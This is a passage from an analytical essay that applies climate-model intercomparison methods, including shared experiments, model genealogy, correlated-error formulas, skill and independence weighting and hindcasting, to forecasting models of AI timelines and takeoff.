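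The CES formula shows why this elasticity matters. Suppose energy makes up 4 percent of the economy's costs and its supply halves. Output falls by 2.7 percent if the elasticity is 1, by 11 percent if it is 0.2, and by 29 percent if it is 0.1. Researchers learned from the comparison that they needed to measure the elasticity, but not what its true value was. AI modellers now disagree about the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation.

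When the forum's later comparisons tested strict climate targets, some models had no solution that met them and so produced no cost estimate. Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol pointed out in *Counting only the hits?* (2010) that the average cost then came only from the more optimistic models. An AI comparison would make the same mistake if it averaged milestone dates over only the runs that reached the milestone.

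In 2010, the US government used three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials gave all three the same emissions scenarios, discount rates and range of climate sensitivity, but kept each model's own formula for damage. They averaged the results with equal weights and got a central value of $21 a tonne, although FUND's estimate was several times lower than the other two.

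That average hid the most important disagreement, which was about damage. A detailed comparison of the three models' components did not appear until 2017, when Steven Rose, Delavane Diaz and Geoffrey Blanford published *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon*. They fed identical inputs to each component separately and found large differences in both the climate and the damage calculations. That year, the US National Academies recommended replacing the three-model average with a framework of separate modules that researchers could test and update individually. AI modellers would benefit from comparing components from the start.

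In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018), Kenneth Gillingham, William Nordhaus and colleagues ran six models over the same grid of values for population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. This let them separate the effect of these parameters from the effect of the choice of model, and they found that the parameters had the larger effect. The method would be easy to apply to AI, but the result may not hold there, since it depends on which six models were used and how much their equations differed.

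### What AI forecasters have compared so far

No full intercomparison of AI takeoff and timeline models seems to exist yet. Kwa's note for METR comes close to a written comparison, since it lists each way the smaller model differs from the AI Futures Model and identifies which differences make forecasts earlier or later.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces the nearest thing to a shared experiment, a test of how well AI designs experiments. An AI proposes experiments on eight research problems, and a separate AI writes the code so that coding skill doesn't affect the score. The score is how much less computation the AI needs than a human expert to reach the same result. The best model needed less than half as much as the expert, and since December 2025 the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months.

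Jaffe and Sherburn put this growth rate into two forecasting models. In the AI Futures Model, it raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, because the test uses a single chip and problems with quick, clear feedback. The exercise standardises only one input, while a level 2 comparison would standardise all the inputs and the milestones.

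### Four experiments for AI models

A protocol for AI could start with four runs. Each isolates a part of the models that their published dates mix together.

| Experiment | What the organisers prescribe | What it isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | Recorded computation and staff, 2019–2025 | Whether a model reproduces past software progress and AI ability |
| No feedback | A common forecast of computation and staff, with AI doing no research from January 2026 | How much of the forecast depends on AI speeding up research |
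| Frozen compute | The same forecast, but computation stops growing in January 2027 | How much depends on new chips |
| Sudden automation | AI does all AI research from one day to the next, with computation frozen | What drives a takeoff |

The second and third runs also need a control, in which computation grows as forecast and AI does as much research as the model allows. Kwa's model is simple enough to illustrate the comparison. With every parameter at the midpoint of its range and Kwa's own schedules for chips and staff, AI can do 99 percent of AI research tasks by about the start of 2033. If AI does no research from January 2026, it reaches that level only about ten months later. If computation stops growing in January 2027 instead, AI can do only about 83 percent of the tasks at the start of 2033.

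So Kwa's forecast depends far more on chips than on feedback. Neither a median date nor a graph of research output rising by orders of magnitude makes this obvious. The AI Futures Model would probably depend more on feedback, because AI in that model also improves research taste. If so, a shortage of chips would affect the two models' forecasts very differently, even if their dates for full automation were similar.

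All teams should report the same quantities, by month:

- Software efficiency, and how fast it is growing
- Effective compute
- The share of AI research tasks that AI can do
- Research output compared with January 2026, with separate figures for labour, experiments and taste
- The dates of fixed milestones, and the share of runs that never reach them

The milestones could include the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, but some models define neither. Two others would be easier to compare: AI that can do 99 percent of AI research tasks, and software progress ten times as fast as in January 2026. Teams should also be able to answer "not represented", because that is more informative than a number from a model that wasn't built to produce it. For example, Cotra's model has no AI research to switch off, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves research taste,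 hardware and data for future work.

The protocol should specify how companies divide computation between experiments and training or running AI, rather than give a single figure for computation. *GATE* doesn't discuss this division, as Greenblatt notes in a review. Greenblatt also disagreed with some of its modelling choices and suspected that changing the parameters could not compensate for them. Each team should therefore run the protocol's experiments both with its own parameter values and with a common set.

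### Where the models would part ways

The fourth run is the counterpart of quadrupling carbon dioxide. It has two results worth separating: the immediate jump in the speed of research, and whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

The jump could be large because the number of researchers would suddenly grow so much. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's computation could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. These companies now employ thousands. With computation fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply research output by 1.4 to 32 across the production functions compared earlier.

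The models' behaviour after the switch is easiest to compare if they all start at the same speed. The organisers could rescale each model so that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year just after the switch. The table shows four simplified structures rescaled this way. All have β = 0.5 and an initial α of 0.6, which puts the returns to research effort at 1.2. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, so this is the low end.

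| Structure | Software gain after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI labour grows with software (Cobb-Douglas) | 5.8x | 730x | 12 million x |
| The same, but a new AI arrives only every three months | 4.7x | 230x | 80,000x |
| The same as the first row, but with CES (ρ = −0.15) | 5.6x | 200x | 3,000x |
| People still do the last 1 percent of tasks | 3.7x | 20x | 60x |

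The structures' results differ by less than a factor of two after one year but by a factor of about 200,000 after five, although the structures started with the same growth rate and the same values for α and β.

The second row shows the effect of the generation time, which is the term *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Without any delay, the first structure reaches infinity after about six years. Ord shows that if the generation time stays fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite in a finite time, however fast the improvements grow. Three months is a realistic delay, since Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take that long or longer. Ord's argument is a strong reason to distrust any singularity date from a model that updates its AI continuously.

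In the CES version, progress speeds up until software is about 15 times as efficient, then starts to slow because computation limits it. A team that reported only the first year would miss the slowdown.

The last row stands in for Kwa's model, with v = 0.35. The model cannot run the experiment as specified because it divides by the share of work left to people, which would be zero. With 99 percent automation, the closest substitute, progress slows from the start.

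Teams could show all of this on a version of the climate scientists' plot, with the growth rate of software on the vertical axis and software efficiency on the horizontal axis, both on logarithmic scales. The line's starting height shows the jump, and an upward slope means progress is accelerating. The Cobb-Douglas version gives a straight line with a slope of 0.1. The CES version's line starts at the same slope and bends downward, and the line for the version with people falls throughout.

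The AI Futures Model could produce the same curve as the first row for a different reason, if the pace of experiments stayed flat and research taste improved by 52 percent with each doubling of software efficiency. A further run that capped taste at the level of the best human researcher would distinguish the two models, because the cap would remove the AI Futures Model's main source of acceleration and leave the labour-driven model unchanged.

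A run with sudden automation leaves out how quickly AI takes over the work. Tadepalli points out that earlier papers start from full automation, while the newer model derives its conditions from the speed of automation, which researchers can observe today. An optional run could raise the automated share steadily to 100 percent over five years, much as climate modellers raise carbon dioxide by 1 percent a year.

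### Would it work in practice?

The main purpose of a comparison would be to explain differences between models, which is possible with only two. Few teams build models of AI takeoff and timelines, so a comparison might include five or six, too few to support strong statistical conclusions. These models also take far less time and computing power to build and run than climate models. Kwa spent about 15 hours building and writing up the METR model. One researcher could program several sets of published equations and run every experiment on a laptop, and people who expect slow progress could add a model without spending months on it.

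Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Chan and colleagues write that AI companies' reports about automating their own research are incomplete and uneven. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports, including how companies divide research spending among people, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers. Until those figures are available, the history run will rest on estimates, and the organisers should supply low and high versions alongside the best guess. The other three runs need much less secret data because the organisers invent the conditions. Secrecy would still affect the parameter values in those runs, but not the comparison of how the equations behave.

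AI forecasting models also change quickly. In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* models, which were eight months old. At that pace, a comparison on CMIP's schedule of several years would mostly describe abandoned versions. Eyring and colleagues report that some climate modelling centres felt the schedule had begun to distort how they developed their models. AI teams could avoid these problems by running the four experiments automatically on every new version and archiving the results with the code. The archive would also show what each revision had changed.

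A shared protocol might also push teams towards agreement. A team whose result is far from the rest may look for errors only in its own model and adjust it until the difference disappears. Climate science suggests this is not inevitable, since the models in CMIP6 had a wider range of climate sensitivity than those in CMIP5, even after decades of common experiments. The risk is probably greater in AI forecasting, where the modellers know one another and have fewer observations to support an unusual result. The organisers could reduce this risk by collecting every team's results before publishing any, and by asking teams to explain later changes to their equations.

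## Shared ancestry, agreement and weighting

Similar dates from several models are separate support for a result only if the models could have been wrong in different ways. Models that share code, data or assumptions also share any mistakes in them. A shared mistake shifts all their results together, so the models can agree even when they are wrong.

### Family trees of climate models

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, studied how climate models are related using only the models' output. They measured how similar the models' patterns of temperature or rainfall were in control simulations, which have no outside changes such as rising carbon dioxide. A clustering method joined the most similar models into groups, and those groups into larger ones, forming a tree. The tree grouped models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component,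 and successive versions of one model.

*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) looked at the next generation of models. The new models matched observations better, and the poorest had disappeared. But most were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some included ideas and code from other models. Agreement between a new generation and the old one is therefore much weaker confirmation than it seems.

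Groups share components because the components work well. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a scheme for calculating how radiation passes through cloudy air, which is used in several American models and in Canadian, British and Norwegian ones. Sharing has left a few model families dominant. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) describes a study of 167 models from 38 centres, in which the three largest families make up about 70 percent of CMIP6, up from 52 percent of CMIP5.

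Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models an ensemble of 24 was equivalent to. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, and measured how similar the maps were. The ensemble would count as one model if the error maps were identical and as 24 if they were uncorrelated. After removing the error pattern common to all the models, they estimated about 7.5 or 9 independent models, depending on the method. With the common pattern left in, one of the methods gave only three to four.

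The lower figure is more relevant to forecasting, because averaging cannot remove an error that every model has. Pennell and Reichler also found similarities between models from different centres. They estimated that a 25th model would add only 1 to 1.5 percent more information, compared with about 4 percent if the models were independent.

### A family tree for AI models

AI forecasting models are simple enough that readers can see how they are related without a clustering method. The table shows what the main ones share with earlier work, based on their published descriptions.

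| Model | In common with earlier work | Main addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors (Cotra, 2020) | Comparison with the brain, as in Moravec's forecasts | Estimates of the computation needed for training |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson, 2023) | Brain-based requirement | AI research, hardware and investment feedbacks |
| GATE (2025) | Brain-based requirement and gradual automation, as in the Full Takeoff Model | Investment decisions |
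| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | An author of the Full Takeoff Model | Focus on software progress after full automation |
| AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025) | METR's time horizon | A superexponential trend |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Builders and time horizon data of the *AI 2027* model; Jones's growth equation | Research taste; later, uplift and revenue |
| Kwa (February 2026) | Based on the AI Futures Model | Far fewer parameters, and conservative assumptions |

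The models fall into two main branches. Cotra's model, the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* start from the brain, while the *AI 2027* model, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model start from measurements or estimates of what recent AI can do. But the branches are not fully separate, because Davidson, the AI Futures Project and Kwa all took their equations for software progress from growth economics.

Kwa says in the note for METR that none of the smaller model's components is new to AI forecasting. Its parameter values are mostly educated guesses based on other timeline models and on asking around, and its compute schedule after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. So the two models share some numbers as well as equations.

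Forecasters also influence one another directly. AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for uplift partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who sensed that uplift was growing more slowly than surveys implied. Such deference is reasonable, but it means that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are not independent on uplift.

### How many independent estimates?

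A simple formula shows how much such connections matter. Suppose *n* estimates each have an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of independent estimates would have the variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

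Three estimates correlated at 0.8 are equivalent to 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15, independent estimates. The second and third together add only about 15 percent of what one independent estimate would. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analyse this problem more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and find that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

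| Correlation between errors | 3 estimates | 10 estimates | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The row for 0.5 matches the exchangeable reading described earlier, in which the truth behaves like one more model. Under that reading, an unlimited number of models is worth only two independent estimates even without copying, and copying raises the correlation further.

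(One of Pennell and Reichler's methods, applied to estimates that are all equally correlated, gives a similar formula with ρ² in place of ρ. It gives 1.3 for the same three estimates, because it measures how varied the errors are and not how much averaging reduces them.)

The correlation between forecasts' errors can be understood as the share of the error variance that they have in common. Suppose three forecasts of a date have a common error with a standard deviation of two years, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of one year. The correlation is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A single forecast is typically wrong by 2.2 years, and the average of all three by 2.1. But two of the forecasts typically differ by only 1.4 years, so a reader who judged their accuracy by how closely they agreed would be overconfident.

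Nobody can measure ρ for models of AI takeoff and timelines, because that would require many forecasts whose outcomes are already known. The formula is still useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the models being nearly independent.

### When agreement supports a conclusion

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considers whether agreement between climate models could show that a hypothesis is likely to be true, justify significantly more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure.

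Each of these conclusions needs more than agreement. Agreement shows that the hypothesis is likely only if there is good reason to think that at least one of the models is right about it, perhaps because the set covers the plausible options or because similar sets have a good record. It justifies more confidence only if the models are more likely to agree when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. It makes the evidence more secure only if that evidence holds up even when some of the assumptions behind it are wrong. Parker concludes that none of these arguments works for today's climate models and hypotheses about future climate that scientists don't already consider very likely or very unlikely.

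Corey Dethier thinks this is too pessimistic, and argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that related models can still provide strong evidence on a yes-or-no question, as long as they are not more likely to agree on a falsehood than on the truth. Dethier imagines ten models, each 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Dethier divides this by five to allow for common errors, which leaves about 12. That should raise a starting confidence of 50 percent to about 92 percent.

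Dethier calls these assumptions overly pessimistic, but they allow for rather little copying. Dethier divides the combined multiplier of 58 by five, which makes the ten models count as about six independent ones. Ten exact copies of one model would multiply the odds by only 1.5, which is the same as dividing 58 by 38. If Dethier's ten models counted as only three independent ones, which is plausible given Pennell and Reichler's results, they would multiply the odds by 3.4 and raise confidence from 50 to 77 percent. That is still a real increase, so Dethier is right that dependence doesn't make agreement worthless.

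Dethier accepts that agreement between models doesn't settle most questions at the frontier of climate science, but attributes this more to the questions than to the models. Suppose every model of AI timelines gives a date between 2028 and 2031. Those dates also all fall between 2027 and 2033, so the models' agreement cannot favour the narrower range over the wider one. Choosing between the ranges requires knowing how the results are distributed and how large the models' errors usually are.

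The most practical test is from Eric Winsberg's *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* (2018), which proposes that several lines of evidence add support when each one rules out a plausible alternative explanation. To apply this test, a forecaster can list the mistakes that might have produced the agreement and check which ones the models share, without having to estimate ρ.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

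In August 2026, AI Futures Project found similar dates for an Automated Coder whether it set the requirement by coding uplift, time horizon or revenue, and called this "somewhat encouraging". Kokotajlo went further, writing that all three methods had independently given basically the same answer.

The table shows how independent they are. It also compares Kwa's model with the AI Futures Model, which matters for Kwa's claim about 2036.

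| Part of the forecast | Uplift, time horizon and revenue | Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of AI's ability | Different | Different |
| Level needed for the milestone | Different estimates by the same people | Different |
| Growth of computation | Same | Nearly the same after 2030 |
| Equation for software progress | Same | Same form |
| Combining labour and computation | Same | Different |
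| Automation as ability rises | Same kind of curve | Same kind of curve, with different ceilings |
| Research taste | Same | Missing from Kwa's model |
| People choosing the numbers | Same | Different, but in contact |

By Winsberg's test, the agreement rules out a date that depends mostly on a bad guess about the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. If it did, the dates based on uplift and revenue would probably have differed. This is useful because the required time horizon is such an uncertain part of the model.

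But the agreement doesn't guard against mistakes in the rest of the model. If companies can buy more chips than the team assumes, for example, all three dates are too late. The measurements are also related, since companies earn more from a coding tool that speeds up engineers more.

Judgement is another shared source of error. Anthropic's staff surveys imply that uplift minus one doubles about every 3.5 months, after the team's correction for an unusually strong model, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is five months. In the simple three-parameter model, using five months lengthens the wait for an Automated Coder from 15 months to 21. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the team expects this to slow and uses five- to sevenfold. If an Automated Coder required a hundredfold increase in revenue, the slower growth would add between four and ten months.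 Both adjustments may be right, but a forecaster who expects trends to slow will probably slow all of them, which can make the resulting dates agree.

The team tried to avoid fitting the methods to one another. They mostly didn't look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Choosing parameters before seeing the results makes deliberate matching unlikely, but it can't correct for an expectation that affected every choice.

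Agreement between the methods should increase confidence much less if they are correlated than if they are independent. Suppose each of three methods gives the same median date and a standard deviation of two years. Combining them would reduce the standard deviation to 1.15 years if they were independent, but only to 1.86 years, or 7 percent less than for one method alone, if their correlation were 0.8. Kokotajlo made his forecast only slightly more confident than the model's, which seems about right, but it seems wrong to call the methods independent.

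Kokotajlo considers a fourth method. Reality seems to be moving at about 75 percent of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the figure is 60 percent. He calls this another interesting convergence and moves his date one month earlier. This method uses different equations, but the same group wrote the scenario and estimated how closely reality was following it.

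Although the methods agreed, METR's assessment of Anthropic two months later led the team to infer a speedup to which the model had given a very low probability. A better test would be to run all three methods in a different model. If uplift, time horizon and revenue still gave similar dates with Kwa's equations, the agreement would not depend on the AI Futures Model. The team could also ask three groups of outsiders to each choose the numbers for one method without seeing the other groups' choices.

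### Superhuman AI researchers before 2036

Kwa makes a stronger claim in METR's note. After trying variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa expects every reasonable timeline model to give a date before 2036 for superhuman AI researchers, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. Hitting a wall means something like growth in computation and staff slowing around 2030, without architectural breakthroughs or new ways to spend resources on improving AI.

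This is a yes-or-no claim, so agreement between models can support it. Kwa's changes to the AI Futures Model are also well chosen, because most of them slow progress. The smaller model still predicts 99 percent automation in about 2032, which is good evidence that a date before 2036 doesn't depend on superexponential growth in time horizons, full automation of coding or a separate boost from research taste.

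It is much weaker evidence about what the two models have in common. Both assume that automation follows a logistic curve in effective compute and use the same kind of equation for software progress. Kwa's conditions also exclude several ways these assumptions could fail. A forecaster who thinks a wall is fairly likely can accept Kwa's claim and still expect superhuman AI researchers after 2036.

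Kwa's claim also depends on which models count as reasonable. The median dates from Cotra's model and the Full Takeoff Model were 2050 and 2045, although for somewhat different milestones. A defender of the claim could fairly answer that these models are old and that AI has since progressed faster than they predicted. But Kwa also reports in the note that the AI Futures Model can give 2049 with a different value for one constant. Kwa distrusts the time horizon method behind that result, so the claim depends partly on a judgement about which methods to use.

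Kwa's model can itself give later dates, but only if automation is slow (1/v above about 3.6) and software quickly gets harder to improve (a high β). These values are within Kwa's ranges but near the ends, so such runs are unlikely.

The claim now looks likely to be right, since Lifland and his colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. The new evidence about how fast AI is already speeding up research is the strongest reason to believe it, and the agreement between related models adds less.

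### Equal weights and Bayesian weights

The simplest way to combine models is to weight them equally, which climate scientists call *model democracy*. Most studies do this, and it prevents anyone from choosing weights to get a preferred answer. But it ignores how good each model is, and it gives a family of related models more influence just because it has more members.

*Bayesian model averaging* uses data to set the weights. The forecaster assigns each model a starting probability, then updates it according to how well the model predicted the data:

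P(Mₖ | D) ∝ P(D | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ)

The combined probability of an event is the average of the models' probabilities, each weighted by P(Mₖ | D), the probability of model Mₖ given the data D.

Cael et al. averaged their six versions of a simple climate model. The combined median for future warming was higher than the most probable version's. Because that version probably underestimates future warming, averaging partly offset its error.

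The weights are only as reliable as the assumptions about errors in the data. Cael et al. warn that temperatures in neighbouring years are related, so treating them as independent exaggerates how well the data can identify the best model. AI benchmark results have the same problem, since successive systems often come from the same company and use similar methods. Suppose each of 11 results favours one growth curve over another by a factor of 1.2. If the results are independent, the probability of the favoured curve rises from 50 to 88 percent. If they contain only as much information as four independent results, it rises to 67 percent.

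Bayesian averaging doesn't correct for duplicates either. If all models start with equal probability, three copies of one model together get three times the weight of a single model that predicts the data equally well. A forecaster can fix this by assigning a starting probability to each family of models and dividing it among its members.

### Weights for skill and independence

Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble*, give models less weight if they are similar to others. In 2017, Reto Knutti and several co-authors combined this idea with a weight for skill:

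wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² / a²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Dᵢⱼ² / b²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i and observations, and Dᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers all the other models. The numerator falls as a model gets further from observations, so more skilful models get more weight. The denominator estimates how many times the ensemble contains the same model. It is 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for a model with one exact copy. The constants a and b determine how quickly the weights change with distance.

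If three of four equally skilled models are near-duplicates, equal weights give those three 75 percent of the total. Under the formula, each near-duplicate has two close copies, so its weight is 1 / (1 + 2), or one third, while the fourth model's weight is 1. The three near-duplicates then have a combined weight of 1, and their share falls to 50 percent. If they give a date of 2029 and the fourth model gives 2037, the weighted average moves from 2031 to 2033.

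The result depends on the constants. If the three related models are a distance of b apart, they count as only partly similar, and their combined share falls to 63 percent instead of 50. Lower accuracy can also offset the fourth model's independence. If its numerator is 0.37 and the others' are 1, the combined share of the three near-duplicates rises back to 73 percent.

The forecasts by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and Kwa are close to the four-model case. The first three use the same equations with different numbers. Kwa's model is related but simpler, so it shouldn't get the 50 percent that the formula gives to an unrelated model. If its similarity to each of the others is 0.5 on the formula's 0-to-1 scale, the three together get 68 percent of the weight and Kwa's gets 32 percent.

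Choosing how to measure the distance between AI models is harder than calculating it. Two models can give the same date for different reasons, as Kokotajlo's parameter changes showed, so similar dates don't prove that models are related. Katzenberger and colleagues cite an argument that shared code is a better guide to dependence than similar results. Looking for shared structure suits AI models because anyone can compare their published equations.

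Independence alone would be a bad basis for weights, because a model can be unusual because it is wrong. Cotra's model would get a high independence weight partly because it leaves out AI's contribution to AI research. The formula therefore needs the skill term too, but Katzenberger and colleagues warn that weighting can favour groups of similar models with mainstream results and penalise outliers that contain useful information.

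### The hot-model problem

Climate sensitivity in the CMIP6 models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2022) notes that several models had much higher sensitivities than assessments based on multiple kinds of evidence, such as the IPCC's. These became known as *hot models*. A simple average of CMIP6 would have given them full weight and projected more warming than the IPCC thought the evidence supported.

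Family structure was part of the problem. Kuma finds that some model families tend to be relatively warm and others relatively cold, and that weighting by family can partly reconcile the CMIP5 and CMIP6 averages. One correction for over-represented families lowers the median sensitivity of CMIP6 by 0.43 °C. Differences in model skill were the other part of the problem. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a study in which weighting reduced projected warming because some of the models that projected high warming matched observations less well.

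The IPCC kept the hot models in its 2021 report but limited their influence on its main projections of global temperature. It estimated climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, including the physics of feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century and ancient climates. For the main projections, it combined the CMIP6 results with constraints from observed warming and with a simple climate model adjusted to match the assessed sensitivity. For many regional results, it reported what would happen at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when each model reached it. A hot model that reached 2 °C too soon could therefore still contribute information about rainfall at that level.

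AI forecasters could copy this last step by comparing how quickly progress accelerates in each model once AI does 90 percent of AI research tasks, instead of comparing models by calendar year. A model that reaches that stage too early might still be informative about what happens next.

Correcting outliers is much harder for AI, because forecasters have nothing comparable to the IPCC's other evidence on climate sensitivity. For example, giving less weight to unusually fast forecasts would have looked prudent in August 2026, but by November it would have made the combined forecast worse, because METR's assessment of Anthropic pointed to even faster progress.

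### Where skill weights for AI could come from

Weighting models by skill requires scoring them, and models of AI takeoff and timelines have few results to score. Scores could come from dated predictions of measurable quantities, such as software efficiency, uplift and revenue, or from tests of individual components, such as Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments on research taste. Either kind of score would have to measure something that affects the forecast. In climate science, a model's accuracy about the past is only weakly related to how much warming it projects, so a good historical score does little to narrow the range of projections.

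For now, each forecaster at the AI Futures Project uses judgement to choose weights for uplift, time horizon and revenue, and the model combines the three results in those proportions. The team gives uplift the most weight because the uplift needed for an Automated Coder is clearer than the time horizon or revenue needed, and because uplift minus one grows more nearly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute than time horizon does. They consider time horizon easier to measure than uplift and a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

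These are sensible reasons, but they concern how easy each method is to use and interpret, and no record of accurate forecasts supports them. The choice of weights also makes little difference while the methods agree. If they gave 2028, mid-2028 and 2029, raising the weight of the earliest from a third to 60 percent would move the average by only about two months. The weights would matter much more if the methods diverged, so the team should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to change them.

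The best default for combining AI forecasting models is probably to give each family equal weight and divide that weight among its members. The forecaster should exclude models that recent evidence has clearly overtaken, and also publish the results under other reasonable groupings. If moving Kwa's model into its own family changes the combined date by several years, readers should know that the date depends on how the forecaster grouped the models.

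## Testing models before the event has happened

Nobody can score a forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive until it exists, which is too late to help anyone plan. But people can test other parts of an AI timelines or takeoff model sooner, by checking its code, comparing its output with data from past years, and recording its predictions for the next few months.

### Four kinds of check

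| Check | Question | What a failure reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Does the program calculate what its builder intended? | A bug |
| Past data | Does the model reproduce years that have already happened? | A bug, wrong inputs or a wrong equation |
| New data | Does it predict results that came in after its release? | The same, but hindsight can't hide the problem |
| Adequacy for purpose | Is it accurate enough, in the right respects, for a particular use? | That it is unsuitable for that use, though perhaps not for others |

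Engineers call checking the code *verification* and comparing the model with reality *validation*. In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that both words overstate what can be shown about models of natural systems. Something outside the model can always turn out to matter, and a different model may match the same observations equally well, as titotal's growth curves do. A match with observations can therefore support a model but cannot prove it true.

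Wendy Parker proposes asking whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A climate model that gets the global average temperature right but puts the rain in the wrong places may be adequate for setting an emissions target and useless for deciding where to build a reservoir. On this view, a close match to data is evidence that a model is adequate for a purpose only if an inadequate model would probably have matched the data less well.

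### A fit is not a test

Climate modellers adjust uncertain parameters until a model behaves realistically, which they call *tuning*. Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described an unusually open case in 2020. The previous model from their group, at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, had warmed too much over the twentieth century. In the new one, they adjusted how clouds respond to warming, which lowered its climate sensitivity to about 3 °C. The new model matches past warming better, but the match doesn't test the model, because its developers used past warming to build it.

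The same applies to models of AI progress. The AI Futures Model takes estimates of today's coding uplift and its growth rate as inputs, so its agreement with those estimates doesn't test it. For the November 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues filtered the model's runs to match the 1.7x speedup, so that match doesn't test the model either.

The team also tried adding an estimate that AI had sped up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. The first filter had not used this number, so it provided a small test of the model. In the runs that passed the first filter, AI's contribution typically grew more steeply between May and November than the rise from 1.2x to 1.7x, so the model tended to get the preceding months wrong even after the team had fitted it to November. Requiring runs to match both numbers favoured slower growth and made the forecast dates later.

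Modellers can also fit a model to the past without adjusting a parameter, by choosing its equations with hindsight. Someone who builds a model in 2026 knows how fast AI improved from 2019 to 2025, and will probably drop any equation that gets those years badly wrong. Setting aside some of the old data as a test doesn't fully solve this, because the builder has already seen it.

### Old climate projections, scored twice

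New data avoid that problem, but a failed prediction still has more than one possible cause. The equations may be wrong, or people may not have acted as the modeller assumed.

In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. In ten of them, the projected warming was statistically consistent with the observed warming.

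They then compared how much the models and the planet warmed per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a model projected 0.9 °C of warming because it assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 watts per square metre, but forcing rose by only 1.0 and the planet warmed by 0.6 °C. The projection would be 50 percent too warm because the assumed forcing was too high. The model's physics would still be right, since the model and the planet both warmed by 0.6 °C for each watt per square metre.

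On this second comparison, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen's group published in 1988. It overestimated warming by about half, mostly because of its assumptions about emissions, especially of methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer.

Hausfather and colleagues didn't have to rerun the old models, because warming is roughly proportional to forcing over a few decades. In a model of AI progress with strong feedback, outputs aren't proportional to inputs in this way, so someone would have to rerun the code with the real inputs.

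### The Full Takeoff Model with newer inputs

People have done part of this for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The model put transformative AI at around 2040 with its original inputs, but later data on computation and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. AI Futures Project says the change corrects some key parameters that were "off by a lot".

So wrong inputs accounted for about a decade of the forecast, which makes the original date a poor reason to expect slow progress. But correcting the inputs doesn't show that the model's equations are right. Hausfather and colleagues could compare their corrected projections with measured temperatures, whereas the Full Takeoff Model's corrected date is still a forecast.

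The second half of the test would need an output that people can already measure. A researcher could enter the actual spending and computation for 2023 to 2026, then compare the model's predicted share of automated tasks or rate of software progress with the best estimates for 2026. Effective compute would be a poor input because modellers infer it partly from how capable AI systems are, so the input would already contain some of the answer.

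### How a hindcast found a bug

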